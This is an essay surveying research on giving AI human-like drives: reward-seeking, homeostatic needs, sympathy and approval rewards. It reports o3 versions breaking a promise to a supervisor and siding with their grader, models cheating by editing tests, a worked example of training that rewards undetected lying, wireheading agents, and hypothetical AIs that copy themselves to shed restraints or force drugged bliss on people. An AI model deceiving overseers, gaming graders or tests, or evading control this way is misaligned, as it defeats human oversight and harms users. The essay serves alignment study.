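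If this view is right, copying the human reward function would be a poor way to give an AI human motives, because the AI would be kind only while kindness was rewarded. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers a superintelligent AI that wants people to admire it. It could brainwash them into adoring fans, then alter their brains so they could feel more admiration than any human ever has.

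### Strengthening whatever came before

Alex Turner rejected this expectation in his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target". He thinks that reward changes an agent, and that the agent may or may not want reward. When a reward arrives, the learning algorithm strengthens the computations that led to it. If those computations were about the coin, the agent will tend to pursue coins. If the agent never thinks about reward, the algorithm can't strengthen thoughts about reward.

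People can credit a feeling to the wrong thought. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett describes feeling butterflies in her stomach on a date and deciding that she had found true love. Later that evening she discovered that she was coming down with the flu.

The order of events also matters. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026) describes the "hot stove effect", in which one bad result at the start makes an animal or person avoid an option from then on. Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal nine times out of ten. One customer gets the bad meal on her first visit and never returns, while another gets a good one and becomes a regular, even though the two may have identical reward functions. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* applies the same reasoning to AI and argues that exploration determines which motivations the reward function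 evaluates.

On Turner's view, someone who copied the human reward function would also have to control what the AI was thinking about when rewards arrived, and the order in which they came, so upbringing could matter as much as innate drives. His view also offers some hope, because a flawed reward function need not produce a flawed agent. An AI that came to care about people early on might never try the loophole that would have changed what it cared about.

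The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Turner doesn't rule out an agent coming to want reward, and Højmark and colleagues accept that a model can earn high rewards without any concept of reward. They need to find out how often thoughts about reward arise during training, and how much those thoughts increase the reward earned.

### Too little correction and too much

Byrnes agrees with Turner that a brain-like AI wouldn't automatically try to maximise its future reward. It would choose whatever its learned value function rated highly. That function would only roughly track reward, though further rewards would keep correcting it. Byrnes sees dangers in both too little correction and too much.

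With too little exploration, the agent keeps running to the right even after the coin has moved, while with too much, it learns to exploit flaws in the reward function. If a bug in the game gives reward without any coin, the agent gets more reward than it predicted and raises the value of using the bug. The learning rule would make the same kind of correction if the agent found a better way to reach the coin, because it responds only to the error in the prediction.

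In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes compares punishing an AI for lying, which sounds like a good idea, with punishing it for getting caught lying, which sounds like a bad one. The two are the same, since the punishment can only follow lies that somebody detects. Suppose the AI's reward is 1 for an undetected lie and −5 for a detected one. While people catch 40% of its lies, its average reward for lying is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4, and it learns to dislike lying. If it later gets better at lying and people catch only 5%, the average becomes 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.7, so the training now rewards lying.

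If the AI's values now hardly change, it keeps disliking lies, as its designers wanted, even though that dislike doesn't match its reward. If its values keep changing and it sometimes tries a lie, it learns to deceive its designers. The designers would want reward to change the AI's values less here than in the coin game, so no single rate of change is safe for both. Someone copying human rewards would also have to find out how readily human values change in response to new rewards, and perhaps choose a different rate for each kind of value.

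Byrnes has not resolved this question for the pride he hopes would keep an AI honest. He points out that people can care about how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. Nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character into liking them, so this sort of pride doesn't seem to be a plan for getting approval. But people also tend to start behaving strangely or badly without social contact, which suggests that pride depends on occasional real approval or shame. He wonders whether programmers could adjust some parameter so that an AI needed less of this than people do, but he sees reasons to doubt it.

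### People who turn down drugs

Most people believe that heroin would feel extremely good, and they still don't want to take it. This is evidence against the idea that any intelligent agent will pursue the largest reward it knows about. Turner and Byrnes can easily explain why people don't want heroin. If someone has never taken it, no reward from it has strengthened the thought of taking it, and the thought mostly reminds her of ruined lives.

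However, a person who cared only about her total reward might refuse heroin too. If a week of heroin gives her 100 units of reward and then lowers her reward by 5 units a week for the next year, she loses 160 units overall. To tell the explanations apart, one would have to offer a drug with no drawbacks. Many people say they would turn that down too, but this is weak evidence, because their distaste may come from what they know about real drugs.

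Many people who accept the drug come to want it badly, much as flies kept seeking an artificial reward despite electric shocks. So experiencing a reward may be enough to make someone want it, even though knowing about it isn't. A person can go through life without trying heroin, but an AI that tries millions of actions during training may find its equivalent long before it can form an opinion about whether to try it.

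People refuse the drug partly because they can foresee how it would change what they want. An AI could likewise protect its values by avoiding experiences that would alter them. That would be welcome if its values were good, but an agent that valued running right could use the same strategy to avoid any level where the coin had moved.

### Language models and their graders

Language models now provide some direct evidence. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, where a grader might run the code and check the results. A model that wants to please the grader and one that wants to help its users will behave the same way whenever the grader rewards helpful work. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about the grader and measured the effect on the models' behaviour.

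Researchers started from four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a compact way of writing loops and OpenAI's leadership preferred the ordinary way. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The two parties had to disagree because, in early tests, models that had learned one party's preference assumed that the others shared it. The documents described only preferences and never showed a model acting on them. If the first copy then wrote compact loops 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap in the grader's favour would be 40 percentage points.

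Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. They changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

In a further test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. In the documents, either the grader rewarded finishing and the leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

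| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing that the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so believing that the grader wanted the task finished didn't make it much less honest. The belief that the grader wanted honesty made it keep its word. The results were similar in a test that tempted the models to falsify reports.

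The researchers also tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained them on programming tasks. On short tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, against 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points against 2.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, and mostly from short tasks. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. The models may really differ, but Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents extensively before the method worked, and they warn that a negative result on a new model may only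 mean that the documents did not work on that model.

It's also unclear what the late version of o3 wanted. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that current models mostly try to please the grader without an ulterior motive, while *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* concludes that, for late o3, "we can't tell what it is". Either way, the study is evidence that a model can come to care about its grader's judgement. This is consistent with Turner's account, since thoughts about the grader may often have come before high scores.

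### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for working out which training pressures make a trait more common. A trait could be politeness or a tendency to reason about the grader.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests a related tool on small language models, the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, if a share p of a model's answers have some trait, the trait grows at a rate proportional to

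p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it).

If 20% of answers have the trait and earn 0.3 more on average than the rest, the covariance between the trait and reward is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.048. If only 1% have it, the covariance is about 0.003, and if none do, it is zero, however much reward the trait would have earned. The covariance is positive whenever answers with the trait earn more on average than those without it, even if the trait doesn't cause the higher reward.

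The blog post *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose a model gets 1,000 practice runs. If they all come from one game, a trick that works only in that game can earn up to 1,000 rewards. If 10 runs come from each of 100 games, each game's trick can earn at most 10 rewards, but working out what the grader rewards can still earn 1,000. In the post's toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still come to dominate if the training is varied enough.

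A commenter on *Physics of RL* objected that arithmetic is also useful across many tasks but isn't reward-seeking. The same is true of understanding what users want. Training on varied tasks therefore favours general strategies, but it doesn't favour reward-seeking over helpfulness. A reward-seeking agent outscores a helpful one only where the grader rewards something users wouldn't want.

This makes the coin problem harder to fix. Moving the coin around during training would stop an agent from earning reward just by running right, but a reward-seeker would still score perfectly, and the added variety might even help to create one.

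The o3 results are a poor guide to how strongly a brain-like AI with human rewards would seek reward. Human lives are far more varied than any set of programming tasks, so people might face the same pressure to become reward-seekers, but they differ from language models in when and how they get rewards. A language model has read about graders and reinforcement learning before it gets its first reward, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward that it already has. A baby receives rewards for years before it could have any idea of what a reward signal is, and by then it has many other motives. Brains also get rewards continually, for passing thoughts and sensations, whereas a model often gets one score for a finished piece of work. Programmers could try to make a brain-like AI more like the baby by giving it no information about its reward signal, but that would stop working once the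 AI could read its own code.

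## How do AI agents with brain-inspired drives behave?

Nobody has yet trained an AI on a reward function inferred from a brain. The closest experiments use either small artificial agents with hand-written drives, such as hunger, or language models fine-tuned with an idea or data from neuroscience. These experiments can show how a type of drive works in a machine, but not whether human drives would make an AI compassionate.

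### Reward as relief

Many of the artificial drives follow a formula from Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin (2014), who treated reward as the relief of a need. The agent has a *set point*, such as a healthy level of blood sugar, and its *drive* D is its distance from that set point. The reward for each step is the amount by which the distance falls:

r = D(before) − D(after).

Suppose a paperclip-making AI has a set point of 100 paperclips and is rewarded for getting closer to it. Going from 90 to 100 paperclips reduces the distance from 10 to 0, so the AI gets a reward of 10. Going on to 110 raises the distance to 10 again, so it loses 10. An ordinary maximiser would gain 10 both times. This is why Mineault and colleagues hope that an agent with satiable drives would stop long before it dismantled a city for materials.

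The AI can't get around the limit by destroying ten paperclips and making them again. It would lose 10 and then earn 10, but if it discounts later rewards by a tenth per step, the 10 it earns is worth only 9. Metoyer (2026) proves in *Satisfied, Not Solving* that an agent's total reward of this kind can never exceed the drive it started with.

Researchers have also used the formula to model alcohol tolerance and cocaine addiction, according to *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021).

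### Making sure of 100 paperclips

A set point limits how many paperclips the AI tries to get, but not how much it does to protect them. Similarly, people stop drinking when they are no longer thirsty but still build reservoirs to secure their water supply. Suppose the AI's set point is 100 paperclips, it has exactly 100, and there is a 1% chance that thieves will take them all. Its expected distance from the set point is 0.01 × 100 = 1. A wall that halves the risk reduces that distance by 0.5, and a second wall that halves the risk again reduces it by another 0.25. Each further wall helps less but still helps, so the AI has a reason to keep building walls if doing so has no downside.

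Designers could make effort unpleasant enough to outweigh the value of a wall worth 0.25. The standard objection is that a lazy but capable AI could copy its own program, delete the laziness from the copy and have the copy build the walls. Giving the AI other needs might not help either, because it could attend to them while the copy worked.

Defenders of homeostatic goals reply that some of the AI's other needs should be ones that the copy's work would disturb, such as a need to keep side effects small. They think homeostasis is necessary for safety but not sufficient. Their position is reasonable, but a set point only removes the AI's reason to turn a city into paperclips, and the AI may still have a reason to control the city. Much of the safety therefore depends on the other needs, which somebody has to specify correctly.

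### Food and drink

In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) tested whether current learning methods can keep a need near its set point. Simulated agents moved around a 5 × 5 grid and lost points whenever their food or water level was too low or too high. Pihlakas used three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, each with three network designs. Each learning agent trained for about a million steps and then faced layouts it hadn't seen before. For comparison, one agent moved at random and another followed handwritten rules.

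| Task | Random agent | Best trained agent | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat as much as possible | 0.9 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| Keep food near a set point | −90.8 | −90.7 | 8.2 |
| Keep food and water near set points | −181.8 | −182.1 | 16.1 |

The best agents did almost perfectly when they had to learn to eat as much as possible, but no better than chance when they had to eat the right amount. The hand-written rules show that this second task was possible. Keeping the layout the same in training and testing raised the best score for food alone only to −72.9. The scores don't show whether the agents ate too much or too little, so they may have failed to learn the task rather than become greedy.

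*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) reports clearer evidence of runaway behaviour. It tested two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on a similar problem without training them on it. Each model read the rules, then chose how much to consume at each of 100 steps, given the levels and rewards so far. Both models mostly stayed on target with one need, but with two independent needs they sometimes managed both for dozens of steps and then drove one far past its target.

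In the most extreme example, GPT-4o mini was supposed to keep a level near 100 and finished 10,978 above that target. Near the end, the model typically gained about 320 points per step for consumption and lost more than 100,000 for excess. It only had to wait, which it could do when it had only one need to manage. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been continuing the pattern of their recent answers instead of responding to the levels.

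They ran ten trials per model on each task, identified the failures by reading the logs, and didn't report how often each kind occurred. Both models are also small, date from 2024, and are far weaker than current models, so the results are a poor guide to what a current model would do. The results are still a reason to test for longer than a few steps, since a short test would have missed most of these failures.

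### A button that satisfies every need

An AI might also find a way to satisfy its needs without doing what they were meant to encourage. Researchers call this *wireheading*. In Metoyer's November 2026 experiment, a simulated agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It received a reward for reaching the goal and had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need grew slowly until the agent satisfied it. Some agents had an extra action that reset all three needs to zero.

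Without the button, 71 of 80 agents learned the task, compared with only 2 of 80 when the button was present. In a second game, all 20 agents learned without the button and none of 20 learned with it.

The agents with the button earned less reward than they could have. An agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75, the drive it started with. One that pressed the button once or twice and then finished the task could earn at least 1.46 in every layout that Metoyer checked. The agents never learned to do this, and their behaviour stayed close to random. Metoyer suggests, but hasn't tested, that agents acting at random pressed the button often enough to keep their needs low, and that the constant small rewards drowned out the rare reward for reaching the goal.

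A penalty of 0.1 for each press solved the problem, and all 20 agents learned the task. Metoyer had predicted that most would still fail. A penalty of 0.01 was too small, and only 3 of 20 agents succeeded.

The needs themselves helped agents learn. In the first game, 11 of 20 agents learned the task from the reward for the goal alone, compared with 20 of 20 when they also had the needs and 1 of 20 when they had both the needs and the button. Even without a button, agents whose needs grew quickly often kept dropping the key and picking it up again. In the second game, almost all of them stopped doing this.

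A distracted agent is less dangerous than one that seizes a city. But the same failure would be more serious if the need were compassion, because the AI could satisfy it by pressing the button instead of helping anyone.

### Feeding a hungry partner

Researchers have built a very simple version of compassion by making one agent's drive depend on another's state. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) expands on an earlier paper, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024). Its first game has two agents, and only one, the owner, controls the food. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step. The owner can eat or pass food to its partner. The game ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

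In the coupled version, the owner's drive is

D = D(own) + 0.5 × D(partner).

An agent's drive is about 3 when its energy is low and about 0.05 when its energy is high. If the partner is hungry and the owner isn't, passing food lowers the owner's drive by about 1.5. Not eating gives the owner a 10% chance of becoming hungry, which raises its drive by about 0.3 on average, so sharing still lowers its expected drive overall. If the owner's drive isn't coupled to the partner's state, sharing only raises it.

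Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of food owner. Owners driven only by their own hunger didn't learn to share, even when they could see their partner's energy level. Owners whose drive also included their partner's hunger did learn to share. Those that couldn't see the partner's energy level passed food often to be safe, while those that could shared mainly when the partner was hungry.

The result in this game almost follows from the rewards, since an uncoupled owner can only lose by sharing. A better test is another of their games, in which both agents moved around an open field and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. A selfish agent therefore had some reason to keep its partner alive, but only the coupled agents learned to help. Artificial fish kept each other company without any social reward, but helping seems to have needed one here. A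 selfish agent that planned better might still work out that helping is in its own interest.

The coupled agents don't need direct access to each other's energy. In a further experiment, the owner saw only its partner's "expression", five numbers calculated from the partner's energy. The owner learned to read expressions by comparing its own expressions with its own energy, then applied what it had learned to its partner. This resembles Byrnes's idea that people recognise other people's feelings with predictors trained on their own feelings. The method worked because both agents used the same rule to turn energy into expressions. An AI without a human body and face couldn't learn to read people this way, though it could learn from examples of people describing how they feel.

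An agent that relies on its partner's expression could also reduce its own distress by changing that expression instead of feeding the partner. Yoshida and Man's agents had no way to do this, so the experiment didn't test whether they would.

### Self and other in language models

The closest equivalent in large language models is *self-other overlap*, which borrows the idea that empathy involves representing other people in some of the same ways as oneself. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu et al., 2024) fine-tuned models on pairs of prompts that were alike except that one was about the model and the other about someone else. The loss was the average squared difference between the model's internal activity for the two prompts. If two units respond with 0.2 and 0.9 to the first prompt and with 0.6 and 0.5 to the second, the loss is 0.16, and training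 pushes it towards zero.

In the test story, a would-be burglar asks the model which room to search, and the model can protect an expensive object by naming the wrong one. Deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.2% in a model with 7 billion parameters, from 100% to 9.3% in one with 27 billion, and from 100% to 2.7% in one with 78 billion.

These are large effects from a simple method. But the honest answer in this story helps a burglar, so the test measures honesty, not concern for anyone's welfare. The training also changed how the models represent people without adding a reward for anyone's wellbeing.

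### Learning morality from brain scans

Another team directly used brain data from an earlier study, which had scanned people with fMRI while they judged stories about moral violations, such as harming someone. The team fine-tuned four fairly small language models to predict these scans from the stories, and also trained them on ETHICS, a set of questions about moral judgement. They hoped that adding the scans would improve the models' answers more than training on the questions alone.

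Fine-tuning did not consistently improve the models' scores. One model gained 1 percentage point on the harder questions and 2.5 on the ordinary ones, which was within the margin of error. The fine-tuned models didn't get better at predicting brain activity either, so they may never have absorbed whatever moral information the scans contained. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about whether that information would help. Even if fine-tuning had worked, it would have improved the models' moral judgement without giving them a human reward function.

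### What a brain recording is worth

In *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, Lewis, Schwab and colleagues (2026) work out mathematically when brain recordings can replace ordinary training examples. They define an *exchange rate*, the number of extra labelled examples that would improve a model as much as one recording. If 1,000 labelled pictures and 500 recordings produce the same accuracy as 1,100 labelled pictures, the 500 recordings are worth 100 labels, so the exchange rate is 0.2.

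In their simplified model, where every relationship is linear, the exchange rate when labels are plentiful is roughly

ρ = (1 − k/d) × σ² / (nm²/(d − k) + δ).

Here n is the number of recordings, d is the number of input features, and k is the number of combinations of those features that the recorded brain activity responds to. The term σ² is the noise in the labels, and δ reflects how hard it is to learn from the recordings. The *misalignment* m measures how much of the task depends on features that the recorded activity does not capture.

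Suppose d = 100, k = 10, m = 0.3, and σ² and δ are both 1. Then 1,000 recordings are worth 450 labels, an exchange rate of 0.45, and 9,000 recordings are worth 810 labels, a rate of 0.09. No number of recordings is worth more than 900 labels, and if the misalignment doubles, this ceiling falls to 225.

Recordings help by showing which features the brain ignores. If visual cortex doesn't respond to a faint pattern in a picture, a network can learn from the recordings to ignore it too, which makes the network more robust when that pattern changes. Once there is plenty of data, recordings don't help with the features the brain does respond to.

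Cost is the main obstacle. In the example, even the first recordings are worth only 0.9 labels each, so they would have to be cheaper than labels to be worth collecting. Lewis and colleagues also simulated fMRI under assumptions chosen to favour brain data. Even then, no recordings were worth collecting if each cost 20 times as much as a label.

The theory hasn't been tested on real recordings, and real brains aren't linear. Earlier experiments that trained networks on brain data reported modest gains, but adding noise or filtering out fine detail might have produced some of them. In the theory, even recordings unrelated to the task can help slightly, so experimenters should check whether scrambled recordings work as well as real ones.

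Moral judgement looks like a poor candidate for this approach, because people can easily label moral examples by saying what they think. Brain recordings might be more useful for reactions that people can't describe or won't admit to. But the theory only covers how well a model performs a task, and a model could predict people's moral reactions perfectly without caring about them.

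## Would the human reward function be a good target for AI?

Even if researchers could write down the human reward function exactly, and engineers could install it in an AI that learns from reward, they would still have to decide whether to do so.

The best argument for copying the human reward function is that humans are the only generally intelligent agents known to develop compassion, and their rewards seem to be part of the reason. Byrnes argues in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that if people can bring about a good future, an AI with sufficiently similar motives probably can too, and that if people can't, the future is bleak whatever the AI is like. A human template would also let engineers use what they know about people to predict how the AI might go wrong. Byrnes finds the idea easy to explain, even to people who want AI to develop faster, so developers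 might adopt it.

The dilemma is incomplete, though. If people do bring about a good future, they will do it as billions of individuals with different motives, most of whom can check one another. Their success wouldn't show that any one of them could safely hold far more power than the rest.

### The case against copying it whole

Human rewards also support things nobody wants in an AI. Byrnes mentions teenage angst, bloodlust and status-seeking. In his theory, even sympathy can lead people to dehumanise outsiders whose suffering upsets them.

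There is also no single human reward function to copy, so anyone copying one would have to choose whose. Mineault and colleagues point out that even one person's rewards change with age and social context. Differences between people may matter more. In a comment on *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes says that sociopaths are the way they are basically because they get little reward from sympathy or approval.

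The philosopher Iason Gabriel, as summarized by Daniel Bashir, separates the technical challenge of aligning AI with human values from the question of what or whose values to use. A perfect measurement of human rewards would help with the technical challenge, but it couldn't settle which values to use. Someone can enjoy revenge and still think it wrong, and learning that the enjoyment is innate gives her no reason to change her mind.

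A person's judgement that revenge is wrong may also come from innate rewards, so an AI with the same rewards might come to judge revenge the same way. But some people with much the same rewards take revenge and are proud of it. Designers need a moral standard from outside the reward function to prefer one outcome over the other.

### Mammalian, cognitive and cultural values

One response is to separate human values by origin. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) divide them into mammalian values, human cognition, and the products of several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. For the mammalian part, they use Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven's list of seven emotional systems: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play.

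They don't claim that mammalian values and human values are the same. Many things that people call values, such as customs about preparing food, are accidents of history, and an AI could learn them by observation, as children do. It would start with a rough estimate of what people want, based on mammalian values, and refine that estimate by observing them. With a better starting estimate, it would need fewer examples and make fewer harmful mistakes. For example, a household robot without one might regard the family dog as food because it doesn't realise that the family loves it.

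Sarma and Hay also hope that the division will make disagreements easier to resolve. If one friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian, the first may really want spice and the second noodles, so a Thai restaurant would satisfy both. Some conflicts between cultures might be resolved the same way. But finding a shared mammalian value doesn't always help, since two animals fighting over a territory already want the same thing.

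The proposal also leaves unclear whether the AI should have these values or only know about them. An AI that helps people should know that they get angry, so rage belongs on the list as a description of people. But Sarma and Hay also describe building an AI around a mammalian goal structure, and that AI would feel rage itself. A later paper, *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018), offers a different division, treating storytelling, gift giving and group affiliation as human elaborations of internal reward systems. If that's right, comparing humans with other mammals would miss some of what is innate.

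Mineault and colleagues argue that an AI needs values that complement human ones. If so, even the shared part of the human reward function may be wrong for it. For example, if people and AI systems all want the highest status, most of them will be disappointed, whereas an AI that enjoyed solving other people's problems wouldn't need to outrank anyone.

The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has suggested the relationship between a mother and her baby as a model for the one between AI and humans. According to Asterisk, he became more optimistic about alignment because maternal instinct lets a baby strongly influence a far more intelligent and powerful mother. Maternal instinct is a rare example of an innate drive that protects the weaker party. But mothers favour their own children and often overrule them, and most adults would not want an AI to treat them like babies.

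### Editing the drives

Byrnes thinks most human social drives, including lust, loneliness and the desire to be feared, would be of no use in an AI. He would keep Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward but drop their hostile counterparts, spite and the urge to pick fights. All four depend on whether the brain classes the other person as a friend or an enemy, so designers could make the AI always class people as friends.

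In the example of Maya and Daniel, a hated rival's smile gave a reward of −0.4. If designers don't let the friend-or-enemy setting fall below 0.1, the same smile gives 0.04, so the AI never gets pleasure from a rival's misery.

Byrnes argues that an AI without spite could still stand up to bullies, because sympathy for the victims and an ability to plan are enough. He is more concerned that removing a major emotion could damage the AI's ability to understand people's feelings, if it does this by briefly simulating them, as he thinks humans do. The AI might then need a little spite, perhaps only during training. Alternatively, programmers might find and label its concepts of human emotions directly.

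This edit would remove hostility but not status-seeking. Byrnes argues in his essay on social status that genes can't specify a desire for status as such, and that people come to want it through a more general mechanism. If that mechanism is Approval Reward, designers can't remove status-seeking without also losing pride in being honest, because the same reward produces both. Sycophancy, which Mineault and colleagues would like to discard, probably has the same source. The edit also wouldn't prevent indifference, since an AI that sees no one as an enemy could still fail to notice someone.

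Each edit also weakens the original argument for copying humans, because the evidence that human rewards can produce compassion comes from people who have all the human drives. Natural variation between people might provide some evidence about edited versions. Byrnes wants to study how innate drives of different strengths lead to different adult personalities. If some unusually kind people turn out to have very weak spite, that would be some evidence that an AI with equally weak spite could be kind too, but it wouldn't show what happens when spite is removed entirely.

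### Whom the AI would care about

An AI with the right drives could still care about too few things and leave people out, or care about too many and include teddy bears. Byrnes calls this the problem of getting the right "moral circle".

He thinks a person's circle of concern can change throughout life. Someone who has never cared about bees may start to after reading a blog post, or because her friends do. The circle can also shrink when sympathy becomes painful, and an AI with Sympathy Reward would have the same incentive to exclude people from its circle.

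People in ancient Mesopotamia fed and dressed statues of their gods and took them to visit other statues. Byrnes speculates that realistic images triggered adults' social instincts until a cultural change in the centuries around 1300–800 BC. If so, the same innate detectors can support very different moral circles.

He proposes building the detectors with ordinary machine learning, which can already recognise human faces and speech. He leans towards an AI that cares specifically about people and treats animals well to the extent that people want it to. He notes that people mostly want this when it requires no sacrifice from them. Making animal welfare depend on human wishes is a serious limitation for anyone who thinks animal suffering matters in itself, and better neuroscience won't resolve that disagreement. Accurate detectors also don't guarantee that the AI's concern will generalise as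 its designers intended.

### Forced bliss

Sympathy has another problem, even if it works perfectly. An AI that only wanted people to feel more pleasure and less pain might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Or it might kill everyone and fill the universe with *hedonium*, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

Byrnes hopes that Approval Reward would prevent this by producing pride and respect for other people's preferences, since hardly anyone would approve of being strapped to a table. The outcome would depend on how strong each motive was.

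Suppose an AI scores each plan by multiplying the happiness it produces by the strength of its sympathy, then adding 1 if people would approve or subtracting 1 if they wouldn't. Leaving people alone produces 60 units of happiness, drugging them produces 100, and a drug nobody has invented yet would produce 1,000.

| Strength of sympathy | Leave people alone | Use today's drug | Use the future drug |
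|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.6 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 9 | 99 |

With the weaker sympathy, the AI leaves people alone until it invents the better drug, so a balance that was safe in testing could fail later. A motive that ruled out drugging people, rather than just counting against it, would avoid this problem, and Byrnes doesn't say that the two motives simply add up. He argues that very strong sympathy would lead to forced bliss and very weak sympathy would do nothing, so some strength in between should have a useful effect without overriding everything else. He admits that the argument isn't airtight, and he doesn't know the right strength.

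The AI might also bring about a life of drugged bliss slowly, by shifting society's norms until people accepted it. Byrnes replies that an AI that took pride in respecting people would notice what it was doing and object. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, but a single superintelligent AI could plan ahead. He concludes that this outcome might be avoidable in principle but could easily happen in practice.

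### Approval from people with no power

Approval-seeking may work among humans because they can catch and shame one another, but they might be unable to catch or shame a superintelligent AI. The AI might also stop caring what humans think, much as people don't care whether birds approve of them.

An AI that wants people's immediate approval will flatter them, and one that wants their eventual approval has a reason to manipulate them. Fear of getting caught isn't enough to prevent this, because the AI could wait for a plan that was almost certain to work.

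Byrnes's main reply is that he attributes his own honesty to pride, and he thinks such pride could survive an extreme imbalance of power if designers set it up correctly. No human case tests this closely, since even dictators depend on other people to feed and guard them. In the comment thread about sociopaths, Byrnes says he has "strong concerns" that Approval Reward won't work on AGI, though he has no proof that it can't.

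Byrnes's current favourite plan is to build a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", an AI that would enjoy working out what is true and would tell people even when they didn't want to hear it. It would study how the world could protect itself from dangerous AI and discuss the options with people, who would decide what to do. Mistakes in its values might do less damage than if it acted alone. But people might ignore good advice, and a sufficiently persuasive AI could persuade them to follow bad advice. Byrnes writes that "I hate it and expect it to fail", but he thinks the alternatives are worse.

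### Fixed values or changing ones

One remaining dilemma is whether to risk correcting the AI too much with reward or too little. If the correction stops, the earlier lessons may also lose their meaning as the AI's understanding of the world changes.

The other dilemma is whether designers should lock in an AI's values. Locking in today's values would prevent moral progress, and a society that had done this in 1700 might still accept slavery. But if designers lock in nothing, they can't predict what the AI will want after it has changed its mind many times. Byrnes mostly leans towards letting the AI keep learning, because human society already works that way, and he hopes the AI would use foresight to protect what it cared about. However, people have had generations to correct their moral mistakes, while a powerful AI might do irreversible damage within months.

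The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests a less demanding target. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he argues that an AI's motives only have to produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the AI actually encounters, and don't have to be especially human-like. If he is right, it matters less that humans are the only known example of compassion, because a firm refusal to seize power might be enough. He acknowledges that some standard concerns remain. For example, an AI with some long-term goals might still find a harmful plan that its other motives don't forbid.

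### Using it too soon

An incomplete account of human rewards could be dangerous if a developer treated it as finished. Byrnes expects many groups to reach brain-like AGI within a year or two of the first, perhaps within months. He says most of those now working towards it are committed to publishing their ideas and code, and either dismiss the risk of extinction or think it is easy to avoid. One of these groups might install whatever part of the human reward function was available.

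An AI could learn sympathy from videos but would need live people for approval. A hurried developer might therefore include sympathy and leave out the desire for approval, which is supposed to stop the AI from forcing bliss on people.

A sign error could be worse. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games from a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. If the two were swapped, it would become extremely good at losing. The same mistake in an AI with human-like social rewards would make people's suffering rewarding. An AI that cared only about paperclips might kill everyone, but it would have no reason to want them to suffer.

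Byrnes still expects publication to reduce the risk of mass suffering on balance. He thinks programmers will probably give AI systems motives loosely related to human ones whether or not anyone understands how human motives work, so he would rather programmers had better tools. He accepts that reasonable people could disagree. His argument is stronger for knowledge that helps developers detect mistakes than for a partial recipe they could copy without understanding it.

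### Does this apply to language models?

Most of this discussion assumes an AI that gets its motives from reward, but language models get much of their behaviour by learning to predict human text. Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, estimates that even if half of a model's training compute went to reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, that stage might supply only 0.01% of the information the model learned. A commenter replied that goals may take up very little information, so even a small change could matter a great deal, and Byrnes called the commenter's overall view very reasonable.

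An AI can also acquire human vices by imitation, without any innate drive behind them. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (Byrnes, 2026) attributes this to imitation of human text.

| Training signal | Typical misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| Predicting human text | Any human vice, including jealousy and spite |
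| Approval from people | Flattery |
| Automatic checks | Ruthless pursuit of the literal goal |
| Approval from another language model | Tricking the judge |

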